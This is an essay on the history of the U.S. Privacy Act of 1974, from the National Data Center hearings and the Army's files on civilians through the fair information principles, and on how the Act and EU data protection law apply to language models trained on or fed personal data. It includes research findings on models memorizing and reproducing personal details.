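# What the 1970s fight over government databanks teaches about governing AI built on personal data

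## The National Data Center and the making of the Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs how U.S. federal agencies keep and share records about people. It grew out of a dispute that began in 1965, when a group of economists proposed a National Data Center, a federal office that would bring together the machine-readable records of many agencies and open them to statistical research. Congress never created the center, but in the argument over it Americans worked out a set of rules for handling personal records, the fair information practices, which became the basis of the Privacy Act and of data protection laws in many other countries. They wrote the rules for databanks, as computerized collections of records were then called, in which an identifiable office kept files with names in them. Companies and governments now build artificial intelligence (AI) on personal data of every sort,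 not all of it in files like these. How far the old rules apply to AI depends partly on what they were meant to prevent.

### A plan for better statistics

The plan for a national data center began with complaints that government data was going to waste. Federal agencies collected facts for their own publications and often had no further use for the raw data, while outsiders could seldom find out which tapes existed. Yorsz (1976), in *A Study of the Movement for A National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)*, traces the proposal to Richard Ruggles, a Yale economist and adviser to the Ford Foundation, who had found his colleagues increasingly unhappy with the data they could get from the government. The Social Science Research Council, which coordinates academic research, set up a committee under Ruggles, and its members spent about three years visiting agencies.

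They reported in April 1965. They had counted more than 600 major data sets in 20 agencies, on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, according to *Statistical Dèjá Vu* (Kraus, 2013), the fullest history of the episode. They asked the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, to set up a center that would obtain and preserve the tapes and run computations for researchers.

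Economists wanted the individual records because they could not answer their questions from printed totals. A table can show how much tax a group paid, but estimating how a change in the law would affect rich and poor requires recalculating each tax bill under the new rules. Once federal analysts had computers, they did this with a sample of 100,000 returns. Record linkage, which joins records about the same person from different files, would extend the method to schooling, housing and health. The social programs of the 1960s made such questions urgent.

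The Ruggles committee knew that agencies had promised many respondents confidentiality. It proposed to control what left the center by giving researchers either totals or individual records without details that could identify a person.

The Budget Bureau then hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to study the idea. Dunn doubted that moving tapes into one building would achieve much, since the agencies used different formats and categories. "Record association is the paramount need," he wrote in late 1965, and he wanted common standards and a service that would match files on request. But he also attached a list of some 9,000 tapes that could form the center's nucleus for about $260,000. *The Federal Data Center* (Chartrand, 1968), a review for the Library of Congress, lists 5,300 reels from the Internal Revenue Service and 1,900 from Social Security. Dunn later explained that he had mainly wanted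 to save these tapes from destruction until someone could judge their value, but most readers took them for the first installment of a larger collection.

Ruggles wanted more centralization than Dunn did, and he persuaded the budget director to appoint a third group, under the economist Carl Kaysen. President Lyndon Johnson announced the group, which may be why some later accounts, including Holt's *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, treat the center as Johnson's proposal. Kaysen's group recommended a single facility for "all large-scale systematic bodies of demographic, economic, and social data" that the government generated, with as much of the original detail as possible. The center would rank equally with the Census Bureau, under a new director in the Executive Office of the President. Congress had already held its hearings by the time the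 group reported in October 1966.

### The hearings of 1966

Dunn first testified in June, to a Senate subcommittee mainly interested in wiretapping. In July a House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey Democrat, held three days of hearings on the center alone. Ruggles, Dunn and Raymond Bowman, the Budget Bureau's chief of statistical standards, came to talk about efficiency. Gallagher asked what would stop the center from becoming a store of dossiers, files that collect whatever the government knows about a named person, and they could not give him an answer he accepted.

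Part of the difficulty was technical. Members asked why the center could not strip out names and numbers as the data arrived, and Ruggles replied that without them nobody could match one file to another. In Yorsz's example, one tape lists people's incomes, another lists the value of their property, and both contain two men called John Smith. A computer matching on names alone may attach one man's property to the other's income. Addresses help a little, but people move, and they spell their names differently on different forms. A center that did what the economists wanted would therefore have to keep an identifier for each person, with everything from the various files attached to it, just as a store of dossiers would.

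Dunn told the subcommittee that a statistical system produces totals and correlations, while an intelligence system produces facts about individuals. The distinction was real, and the statistical agencies followed it, but it depended on how the staff used the tapes. A later staff with different orders could use the same tapes differently. Gallagher granted that nobody intended to build dossiers. That August, he told the House he was concerned about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into as the years roll by."

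A list of what the center would exclude might have reassured him, but the witnesses had none. By long custom, federal statisticians kept three kinds of records about people apart: administrative records, such as a license or a tax return; intelligence records, such as a police file; and statistical records, such as a census answer. Bowman promised that the center would take no intelligence records, but he could not define the boundary to the members' satisfaction or name files that would fall on either side of it. He also seemed not to know about Dunn's 9,000 tapes. More than half of them came from the tax authorities, which made it hard to defend calling the records statistical.

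The Ruggles and Dunn reports also did not discuss personal privacy, apart from short passages on the disclosure of confidential data. When Gallagher asked why, Bowman said, "I am very sorry," and explained that everyone involved had assumed that the Census Bureau's rules, which had worked well, would apply. Members of Congress were also thinking of other agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service, whose record on disclosure was poor. Two computer experts, Paul Baran of the Rand Corporation and Burton Squires of the University of Illinois, described encryption and programs that could block a series of queries from narrowing down to one person. Both accepted that a clever programmer with access and enough time would get through. Baran thought the best a designer could do was make a break-in cost more than the information was worth.

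Yorsz interviewed eight people, mostly proposers and officials and nobody from Congress, so his picture of honest experts misunderstood by politicians should be discounted somewhat. He still doubts that a better presentation would have saved the plan. Many people objected to centralization itself. Scattered files protected them because assembling a profile took work. Facts also lost their context when they moved to another file, so a couple of speeding tickets could appear in a central file as a "criminal record" with no explanation.

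The press almost unanimously took Gallagher's side. *Time* repeated the image of a "computerized fact vampire," and *The Wall Street Journal* asked Congress to kill the Budget Bureau's "incipient octopus." Dunn wrote to colleagues that he did not have "the foggiest idea what kicked it off." That autumn, Kaysen added a short appendix on privacy to his report and warned a Budget Bureau official that it might need toning down because he "kind of got mad at Gallagher." In the appendix, he argued that Congress could set a legal standard for disclosure and was quite able to tell economic data from a police file.

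The hearings never tested the serious case for the center. Gallagher's subcommittee asked no witness from outside the executive branch what the center might be good for. Kaysen argued in 1967 that the dangers were unlikely enough that the gains in understanding, and therefore in public policy, outweighed them. Congress's Joint Economic Committee agreed that year that the government should establish a statistical center. But both supporters and critics overestimated what computers could then do. The Census Bureau told a committee of economists that it could not match most government files at all, given the state of records and computers at the time.

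### From one center to hundreds of databanks

While the center was in the news, the Senate subcommittee that had heard Dunn, chaired by Edward Long of Missouri, asked federal agencies what personal information they already had. Kraus reports that they had more than three billion records on individuals, including criminal histories, mental health records and financial details. The subcommittee judged much of this irrelevant to the agencies' work and found that some promises of confidentiality meant little or were not enforced. Stopping the center no longer looked like a complete remedy, because the agencies would still have these records.

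The Budget Bureau retreated in stages. In 1967 its officials promised that the center would hold only samples and summaries, never a record on everyone. Late that year Bowman began drafting a bill, which no member of Congress introduced. He favored building privacy safeguards into the law and the computer system, but admitted that he was unsure how to do it. In August 1968 the House subcommittee recommended postponing the center until experts had fully explored the technical means of protecting privacy. If the government built one, the subcommittee's members wanted an independent commission to run it and the data kept in aggregate form so that nobody could pick out an individual.

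Yorsz writes that the idea died in the autumn of 1966. Kraus, working from the Budget Bureau's papers, shows that officials were still planning in 1968 and had given up by 1970. The hearings were the main reason the idea failed, but other causes contributed. Kraus's longer chronology strengthens the case for those that Yorsz himself mentions, such as the strain the Vietnam War put on the bureaucracy and the arrival of a Nixon administration that disliked centralized government.

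Gallagher called the postponement a victory. But by January 1970 he was telling the House that agencies had gone ahead with "many slightly less ambitious versions" of the center. One he had in mind was an Army databank on political protest.

### The Army's files on civilians

Christopher Pyle, a captain in Army intelligence, came across a stack of punch cards with information on ordinary citizens, most of whom had done nothing more subversive than attend a college talk or a church meeting. After leaving the service in 1968, he wrote an article reporting that the Army had agents across the country watching civilian politics and was storing their observations in computers. According to Common Dreams (2020), *The New York Times* turned the article down, *The Washington Monthly* printed it in January 1970, and more than forty newspapers picked it up.

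Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who chaired the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, opened an investigation the same month. His staff eventually obtained some of the files, and the subcommittee's *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972) describes them in detail. Five volumes of a "blacklist" held photographs and personal details of nearly 1,000 people. A computer printout from Fort Holabird, the intelligence headquarters in Maryland, covered almost 4,000. One regional headquarters in Texas reported the equivalent of 100,000 file cards. The entries covered finances, psychiatric records and sex lives, and most of the reports concerned peaceful activity. The Army's own general counsel called the files "the most worthless damn things" he had ever seen. Pyle worked for the subcommittee as a consultant, so the report is not neutral, but it relies on the Army's own printouts.

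Ervin did not think anyone had planned the Army's surveillance system. Pentagon officials had issued vague orders in the middle of a crisis, each level of command had added to them, and the system had grown by "the quiet processes of bureaucratic accretion." Nearly every major Army unit in the country had independently set up its own files. The fear in 1966 had been of a single data center, but the Army had carried out surveillance on a national scale without one.

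Some of the people under surveillance sued, taking the facts of their complaint from Pyle's article. They argued that the mere existence of the system discouraged them from speaking and assembling freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the courts could not decide their claim. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that in earlier cases about a "chilling effect" on speech, the government had regulated, forbidden or compelled something. These plaintiffs knew that the Army was collecting information and feared what it might do later, which he said was not enough without objective harm or a threat of specific future harm. The majority also noted that much of the material came from newspapers and public meetings, and that the Army had since cut the program back and destroyed the databank at Fort Holabird.

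The Court saw the system as a response to the Detroit riot of 1967. Ervin, who had argued on the plaintiffs' side as a friend of the court, wrote that the riots had only expanded a practice that had gone on to varying degrees since 1940. The Pentagon did not clear his staff's report for publication until late June 1972, around the time the justices ruled.

*Laird* left the matter largely to Congress. A person who knew only that an agency was keeping a file on lawful political activity could not challenge it in federal court on First Amendment grounds. People could still sue over particular injuries, but those suits also looked unlikely to produce general rules for record keeping. A government advisory committee came to that view in 1973, in a chapter on privacy law that EPIC, a privacy research group, keeps online.

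By then, Ervin's subcommittee had widened its inquiry to the whole government. Its four-year study ended in 1974 and counted 858 federal databanks containing more than 1.25 billion records on individuals. That total includes only what agencies were willing to report. Some never replied, and Ervin complained of "evasion, delay, inadequate and cavalier responses." The earlier survey, which counted three billion, was also a separate exercise, so the lower total is not good evidence of a decline.

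### The five principles

The advisory committee of 1973 belonged to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which ran some of the largest record systems in the country. Elliot Richardson, then the department's secretary, had set it up the year before. Frances Grommers, a physician, chaired it first, and Willis Ware, a computer specialist at Rand, took over in early 1973. Its members included managers of databanks, two state legislators, social workers and well-known critics such as the law professor Arthur Miller and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. Most of them, by their own account, felt no great urgency at the start, but they changed their minds as they heard testimony from more than 100 witnesses.

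Their report, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, moved the argument away from the question of one center or many. Computers, the committee concluded, were making it "much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people" than for people to affect the systems. An applicant for a benefit or a loan usually has to hand over information to get it. The members saw nothing unfair in such a trade, provided that both sides had a part in setting its terms, and under existing law the individual had almost none. They proposed a federal Code of Fair Information Practice on five principles:

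1. There must be no "personal data record keeping systems whose ..."
2. An individual must have a way to learn "what information about him is in a record and how it is used."
3. He must be able to keep information "obtained for one purpose from being used or made available for other purposes" unless he consents.
4. He must have a way "to correct or amend a record of identifiable information about him."
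5. "Any organization creating, maintaining, using, or disseminating records of identifiable personal data" has to "assure the reliability of the data for their intended use" and to take "precautions to prevent misuse of the data."

Breaking any of the code's requirements would be an "unfair information practice," subject to criminal penalties and private lawsuits. The committee wanted the code to cover every automated system of personal data, public or private, with separate requirements for systems used only for research. It also urged limits on the use of the Social Security number.

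If these principles had been in force in 1966, Bowman would have had to bring three things he lacked to the hearing: a public account of the files, a statement of their uses, and a reason to use tax returns for something other than taxation. The principles apply wherever a record is kept, so they would have covered the Army's scattered databanks as well as a single center. They offer less guidance on whether an agency should collect a fact in the first place. The Army could have gone a long way toward meeting them while still keeping files on protesters, as long as it announced the files and let the protesters correct them.

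### Watergate and the Act

By the summer of 1974, Ervin and three other senators had introduced a privacy bill in the Senate. Ervin had also chaired the Senate's inquiry into Watergate, the scandal over political spying and its cover-up that forced President Richard Nixon to resign that August. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974) records that almost every witness cited the affair. The American Civil Liberties Union's representative called it "the symbolic catalyst" of public interest in privacy, and pointed to the White House's enemies lists and its political use of agency files. The committee added that the threats were many years older than Watergate. The five principles had been written a year before Nixon resigned, and Ervin's survey had been under way since 1971. Watergate created an opportunity to act on ideas that had already been developed,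 and probably won them many votes.

A new plan for centralization also helped. The General Services Administration, which buys equipment for other agencies, was asking for bids on FEDNET, a computer network that would have linked many departments. Gerald Ford, then vice president, publicly objected that the government was building the network before the safeguards. He called for a "privacy impact statement" modeled on the environmental impact statements the law already required.

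The Senate committee thought the five principles were too weak by themselves. It wrote that the right to inspect and challenge a file was not a "sufficient legislative solution to threats to privacy," because it pitted a lone individual against the government. The committee added limits on what agencies could collect, but it replaced the bill's original coverage of private companies with a study.

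The Senate passed its bill on November 21, 1974, and the House passed a different one on December 11. With the session about to end, a few members settled the differences in informal talks, replacing the Senate's permanent privacy commission with a temporary study body. Bushkin and Schaen (1975), in *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, point out that because there was no conference committee, there was no joint report on what the compromise meant. Staff members wrote an analysis instead, but the versions in the House and Senate records differ in places, so anyone who wants to know what Congress intended has to read both. Ford, by then president, signed the Act on December 31.

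The Act applies to federal agencies, and most of it operates on a "system of records," a group of agency records from which the agency retrieves information by a person's name or other identifier. Bushkin and Schaen, who wrote their manual for the officials who had to comply, matched its provisions to the five principles:

| Principle of 1973 | What the Act requires of an agency |
|---|---|
| No secret systems | Publish a system notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, for each new or changed system |
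| Access | Let people see and copy their records, and show them an account of disclosures |
| Limits on reuse | Obtain written consent before disclosing a record for a purpose incompatible with the original one |
| Correction | Act on requests to amend a record, and review refusals |
| Reliability and security | Keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete, and protect them |

The provision in the third row is looser than the principle behind it. The committee had asked for consent to any new purpose, but the Act lets an agency disclose records without consent for a "routine use," a published purpose compatible with the one for which it collected them.

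Other provisions have no counterpart among the five. An agency may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order. With some exceptions, it may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, a rule that addresses the Army affair. Individuals can sue, and officials who willfully break certain provisions commit a crime. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies can exempt many of their systems from much of the act. The Office of Management and Budget, successor to the bureau that had wanted the data center, writes the guidelines for applying the act.

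### Where personal data enters an AI system

The drafters of the 1974 Privacy Act pictured a clerk or a program looking up a name in a file. A language model, an AI system that produces and analyzes text, works differently. Its developers train it on very large amounts of writing. They give it a passage, have it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, so that the correct continuation becomes slightly more probable. Large models have many billions of weights. After a vast number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and further training enables it to answer questions and carry out tasks. The weights contain no row or folder for each person, so an engineer cannot look up a name in them.

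Personal data can enter an AI system at three points. The first is the training data, which developers use to set the model's weights. Much of it comes from the public web, where news stories, forum posts and court documents contain people's names, addresses, opinions and illnesses. A developer may also deliberately train on files about people, as when a hospital adapts a model to its own patient notes. Most of what a model learns from any one page is general patterns of language, but sometimes it retains a specific passage that a user can extract, which researchers call memorization. Deleting the original page after training does not change the existing weights.

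Personal data also enters when someone gives a trained model files to read. A caseworker might paste in an applicant's benefits file and ask for a summary, or an agency might connect the model to a database so that software can find relevant records and add them to the model's input. Neither changes the model's weights. The file remains in an ordinary record system, although the company running the model may now have copies in its logs.

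The third place is the model's conversations with its users. The company behind a chatbot usually stores these conversations, and many chatbots keep notes on a user from one session to the next. A model can also infer things the user never stated. For example, someone who asks about insulin doses and low-sugar recipes probably has diabetes or is looking after a person who does. Such a guess may be wrong, and it may not have been in any file before the model made it. If the company later trains a new model on those conversations, both the user's words and the guesses in the replies become training data.

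## What counts as a record, and whether a trained model holds any

Whether the Privacy Act of 1974 covers personal data in an AI system depends on how the law defines a few terms. It defines a record as "any item, collection, or grouping of information about an individual" that an agency maintains and that contains a name, a number or another "identifying particular," such as a fingerprint or a photograph. An individual is a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. Most of an agency's duties apply only if it has a system of records, which means it retrieves records by one of those identifiers. A file full of intimate details may therefore fall outside those duties if staff look it up some other way.

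Courts disagree about when information is "about" a person. A Justice Department digest of rulings on the Act sorts the federal appeals courts into three groups. The Second, Third and Fourth Circuits count any information that an identifier links to a person, even an out-of-date home address on a roster. The Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require the information to reflect "some quality or characteristic" of the person. The Fifth and D.C. Circuits require the information to be about the person, but it need not describe a trait. On that reading, the D.C. Circuit held that a labor agency's case-tracking files were not records about the examiners whose initials appeared in them, even though a manager could use the files to judge the examiners' work. A language model makes such inferences easy, and under this ruling the Act does not cover the files they are drawn from.

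The retrieval test has two parts. Under the Office of Management and Budget's 1975 guidelines, the files must have a built-in way to look people up by an identifier, and the agency must actually use it. The leading case, *Henke v. Department of Commerce* (1996), concerned a database of grant proposals with a field for each applicant's contact person. The agency admitted that it could search by that field, but the D.C. Circuit found no system of records on the contact people because nothing showed that staff regularly did so. The court told judges to consider the agency's function, its reason for gathering the information and its actual practice. It added that "even a few retrievals" by name may be enough when an agency compiles information to investigate people.

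Congress seems to have chosen this test to save labor. The Fifth Circuit called it a compromise between giving people access to their records and sparing agencies a search through everything they own for "mere mention of an individual's name." In 1974, clerks had to search through paper. Software can now do much of that work in seconds, which weakens the original reason for the limit.

### The same letters, filed three ways

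Suppose a federal benefits office receives several thousand signed complaint letters a year. One is from Ana Ruiz, who describes her illness and says a caseworker lost her documents.

If the office files the letters by the writer's name, it has a system of records, and the Act applies in full. The office must publish a system notice, Ruiz can see her letter and ask for a correction, and the office needs her written consent to disclose it unless an exception applies. A court might still decide that the letter is not her record. The Ninth Circuit once held that an employee's letter accusing his company of mismanagement was about the company and only indirectly about him.

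Now suppose the office files and retrieves the letters by date. Courts have repeatedly ruled that files an agency retrieves by date, case number or job description are not systems of records. Ruiz then has no right under the Act to see or correct her letter, and the rule against disclosure does not apply. But if the office uses the letter in a decision against her, the D.C. Circuit still lets her sue over inaccurate or incomplete information, even though the letter is not in a system of records. The ban on recording how people exercise their First Amendment rights also applies to records outside such a system. The same court applied it to a videotape of a staff meeting that an agency kept in an envelope with nobody's name on it, so the ban might cover a passage in which Ruiz mentions a protest she attended. Some courts have also warned agencies not to choose a filing method to defeat people's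 right of access.

The third office scans the letters into one unsorted folder and lets staff use a language model to ask about them. If staff ask only for the most common complaints in March, nobody has looked up a person, and the legal result is the same as if the letters were filed by date. If a caseworker asks what Ana Ruiz has written, that is retrieval by name. Asking such questions every day probably makes the folder a system of records, though asking one probably does not. Cases in between are open to dispute. In *York v. McHugh* (2012), a district court held that an Army shared drive was not a system of records, although a woman had found her own medical information on it by searching for her name. She had no evidence that Army staff used the drive that way. An office that bought a model so that staff could ask about people would find it harder to argue that they don't retrieve letters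 by name.

Staff can also ask the model which writers seem to be mentally ill and get back a list of names without entering one. This problem is older than AI. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a reform plan from the office of Congresswoman Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, describes a federal study commission's finding in the 1970s that the Veterans Administration had produced lists of names for another agency by searching on psychiatric diagnosis, age and other attributes. The Act's wording does not cover such a search. It is less clear whether the Act applies when a caseworker asks if anything in the files bears on a new application, and the software picks out the applicant's name and searches for it. It seems better to treat this as the agency's own retrieval, since the agency runs the software. But the rulings in the Justice Department's digest stop in 2020, before agencies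 had such tools.

In a June 2026 assessment of its language-model service, USAi, the General Services Administration (GSA) concluded that no system notice applies because personal information "is not regularly retrieved by personal identifier." GSA acknowledged that prompts and uploaded files may contain information about the public and that it keeps the raw exchanges for 30 days. But the assessment also lists reports that administrators can produce on individual users, including activity tied to their accounts, which looks like retrieval by identifier, at least for the agency's own staff.

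The Department of the Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment for the Treasury ChatGPT Enterprise* (2026) describes the product as a support tool and "not a system of record." Treasury applies an existing notice to employees' accounts and argues that personal data in a prompt came from another Treasury system whose own notice already covers it. This argument has some support in a Tenth Circuit ruling that a tax database drawn from two existing systems was not a new system, because only the same people could use it, and only for the same purposes. But Treasury offers ChatGPT across the department for "a broad spectrum of use cases," so a ChatGPT summary of personal data may well reach people and serve purposes that the original notice did not mention.

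### Whom the Act leaves out

Foreigners without permanent residence generally have no rights under the Act, though a 2015 law lets citizens of certain countries sue under parts of it. Dead people and companies have no rights under it either. The Act's main provisions impose no duties on state and local agencies, courts, or the White House offices that only advise the president.

The Privacy Act also does not cover private firms, except contractors that run record systems for an agency. An earlier edition of the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* cites dozens of rulings to that effect and notes that federal funding or regulation does not bring a firm under the Act. A company that trains a language model on the public web therefore has no obligations under the Act to the people whose details it collects, though other laws may impose some.

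### What a model retains

If the benefits office trained a model on the letters instead of using one to search them, the model might memorize parts of them. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model assigns a very high probability to a sequence it has memorized.

The probability that a model produces a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to each piece in turn. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model produces a ten-digit phone number one digit at a time. If training has left no trace of the number, each digit has a one-in-ten chance, and the full number has a chance of one in ten billion. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 95 percent, the full number comes out about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Anyone who supplies the right opening words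 can then usually get the number within a few tries, even though the weights don't contain it as a string of digits.

Researchers commonly test for extraction by taking 100 tokens, or word fragments, from the training data, giving the model the first 50, and counting a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. This test misses copies that differ by a comma. It also works poorly for phone numbers and addresses, which are much shorter, so some researchers test for those directly.

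*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested whether models would reproduce 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from training data when given the text that came just before each one. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6 percent of them exactly, or about 66, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 percent. Memorization rose with model size and length of training. The risk to the people concerned is probably lower than these figures suggest, because anyone who has the text leading up to a phone number can often find the number in the same place.

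The experiment in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) used no such head start. The researchers prompted GPT-J-6B, an open model, 5,000 times with only a blank email header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses that appear in the model's training data, in a well-known collection of messages from the failed energy company Enron. Checking the addresses against the training data was essential because a model asked to continue "please send an email to" will nearly always write something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists.

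Both experiments used small models, several years old, whose training data researchers could inspect. Developers of commercial models rarely disclose their training data, so the evidence about those models comes from books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the researchers mostly started with books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized heavily. They extracted long, nearly word-for-word passages from commercial models and, in a few cases, entire books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They claim only that the extracted text was in the training data. Their results show that commercial models can keep more than general patterns. But the results are weak evidence about private people, because a famous book appears many times in training data, while an ordinary person's address may appear once.

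An agency is more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on the agency's own files. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning increased the number of personal details researchers could extract from models with fewer than 4 billion weights, but not consistently from models with 8 to 12 billion. Extraction rates also differed across seven languages. The personal details were synthetic, so the rates may not be the same for real case files.

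A trained model can thus hold recoverable information about some people, and nobody can find out which people by reading the weights. A panel of 12 experts convened by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, warns in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that data can persist in AI systems and that separating out the sensitive parts may be difficult.

For most purposes, the Privacy Act doesn't require deciding whether a trained model holds records. A memorized phone number with a name attached might be a record, but the Act's main duties would still depend on whether the agency used the model to look people up. If the benefits office trained a model on Ruiz's letter and staff then regularly asked it about complainants by name, the office would come close to having a system of records. An agency that only used a commercial model to draft letters would not, however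 much the model had memorized.

### Hamburg and the European Data Protection Board

European regulators have had to address this question directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, covers automated processing of any information relating to an identifiable person, however the holder looks it up. If a model's weights contain such information, even storing the model falls under the law.

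Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a trained language model holds no personal data. Before training, software breaks text into fragments, and the authority reasoned that a fragment of a name identifies nobody. The weights then capture how fragments relate to one another across the whole training text, but contain nothing that points to one person the way a customer number does. On this view, a model that prints someone's name generates the text anew. The authority knew about extraction attacks but thought they generally took disproportionate effort, and the GDPR counts only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. It concluded that people cannot demand access to the weights or erasure from them, though they keep those rights over what goes into an AI system and what comes out. It also held that training on personal data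 must still comply with the law, but that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The European Data Protection Board, through which the EU's national regulators agree on common interpretations, took a different view that December in Opinion 28/2024. It reasoned that information about people in the training data may survive in the weights in mathematical form, and that someone may be able to extract it. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data from it directly and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. It is not enough that the developer never meant the model to reveal personal data. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case, and the developer has to document its claim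 that the model is anonymous. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR continues to apply to it, and unlawful training may affect whether others can lawfully use it.

Hamburg looks mainly at the form in which a model stores information, and the Board at what people can recover. The Board's approach is better, because an encrypted file also contains no readable names, yet it holds personal data for anyone with the key. Hamburg's point about effort also depends on the model, and 5,000 blank email headers take little effort. But Hamburg's description probably fits most people whose details a developer collected, since many of them will have left nothing in the weights that anyone could recover. The Board's test does not make the whole training set personal data, but it does require developers to show that recovery is very unlikely, and a failed attack does not prove that a better one would fail.

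Later developments have made the answer depend more on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data labelled with a code instead of a name may be personal data for one holder but anonymous for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people. That November, the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the change. Under such a test, the same weights might be personal data for a developer that still has the training files and anonymous for a customer, unless the customer could draw out names with ordinary questions.

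Courts in two copyright cases decided in November 2025 differed on what a model's weights contain. A Munich court found that OpenAI's models held copies of song lyrics, because short prompts made the models reproduce them. The High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image model, was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it did not store them. Neither court was interpreting the definition of personal data.

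### Purposes instead of systems

Trahan's office would drop the retrieval test. It wants the Privacy Act to cover all personally identifiable information that an agency processes for a purpose set by statute, with stricter rules for riskier purposes. The *Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025*, a bill from Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, would likewise define a record as any personally identifiable information an agency processes, including information "reasonably linkable" to a person. Trahan's plan also borrows from Robert Gellman, a former congressional staff member who has drafted a replacement for the Act. The basic unit of his draft is an agency activity, meaning "any agency function, program, or operation" that processes records about people.

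Under any of these proposals, Ruiz would have the same protection in all three offices, because each is handling complaints. The search for mentally ill writers would count as a use of personal data, and the agency would have to justify it. Regulators would also have less need to settle what the weights contain, since training a model on the letters is itself a use of them. EPIC has a similar but narrower proposal that agencies obtain written consent before training an AI system on a person's information.

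An agency can, however, restate a purpose more easily than it can hide a file. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to share and consolidate records for the "identification and elimination of waste, fraud, and abuse," a purpose so broad that almost any collection of records could serve it. Two months later the Department of Agriculture cited the order, among other authorities, when it asked states for the names, birth dates, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who had applied for food assistance. Lawsuits have held up that effort. Trahan's office responds that Congress should take away the president's power to create purposes by executive order. But its definition of a statutory purpose includes purposes an agency can reasonably infer from a statute, and the office concedes that Congress would probably need to devise a test for such inferences.

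The retrieval test is still hard to defend. It depends on staff habits that outsiders can rarely observe, and it leaves out the searches that language models make easiest. A better reason to keep some rule about systems is that inspectors can find a database and compare its contents with what the agency has published. If no one can check an agency's stated purpose against the data it holds, the agency can satisfy a rule about purposes on paper alone. The law could therefore base the agency's duties on purpose and also require it to list each collection of personal data and each model it has trained on one. For a model, the list would have to name the files used in training, because an inspector could not identify them from the weights.

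## Finding out what is held and correcting it

The Privacy Act already requires agencies to publish notices listing their record systems. Congress meant these notices for the people in the files as well as for inspectors. A person who reads one should be able to find her own record and get its errors corrected. The notices serve three of the five principles of 1973: no secret systems, a right to see one's record, and a right to correct it. A person has to know a system exists before she can ask for her record, and she has to see the record before she can dispute what it says.

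### From the notice to the correction

The U.S. Code requires nine items in a system notice. The agency must give the system's name and location, the categories of people and of records in it, the categories of sources, and every routine use, including who will use the records and why. It must describe how it stores, retrieves, protects and disposes of the records, and give the title and address of the official in charge. It must also explain how a person can find out whether the system contains a record on her, and how she can see and contest it. The public gets 30 days to comment on any new routine use. An official who willfully keeps a system without a notice commits a misdemeanor and faces a fine of up to $5,000. Oddly, the list does not include the purpose of the system as a whole, and in 2008 GAO suggested that Congress consider adding it.

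Suppose the benefits office in the earlier example also keeps a case file under Ana Ruiz's name, and an entry in it wrongly states that she missed an interview. Ruiz writes to the office, proves who she is and names the record system. The office must let her read the file, with a companion if she likes, and give her a copy in a form she can understand. It may charge her for the copying but not for the search. She can also ask for an accounting of disclosures, which is a log of when, why and to whom the agency gave her record. The agency need not log disclosures to its own staff or under the Freedom of Information Act, and it need not show her those it made to law enforcement.

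She then asks the office to amend the entry. It has ten working days to acknowledge her request, and must "promptly" either make the change or explain its refusal. If it refuses, she can appeal to the head of the agency or a designated official, who normally has 30 working days to decide. If the appeal fails, she can add a short statement of disagreement, and the agency must mark the entry as disputed and include her statement whenever it discloses the record. She can also sue, and the judge decides the question afresh. If she wins at any stage, the agency must notify everyone in its log of disclosures, so that the correction reaches those who received the mistake.

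Agencies also have duties that apply even when no one makes a request. They must keep any record they use in a decision about someone accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair to that person. They must also make reasonable efforts to check most records before giving them to anyone outside the federal government.

### Files a person cannot see or correct

Ruiz would have almost none of these rights if the file belonged to the FBI. The Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020) lists ten exemptions. One is automatic and covers information that an agency compiles in anticipation of a civil lawsuit. To use any of the others, the head of the agency must issue a rule and publish the reasons.

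The two broadest exemptions cover the CIA and agencies whose principal function is enforcing criminal law, which courts have held to include the federal prison service and inspectors general. These agencies can exempt records from people's rights to see and amend them, and from the duty to keep records accurate enough for fair decisions. They cannot exempt themselves from the limits on disclosure, the ban on recording First Amendment activity or the core of the notice requirement. Even the CIA has to disclose publicly that its systems of records exist, although its notices can omit where the information comes from and how to request it.

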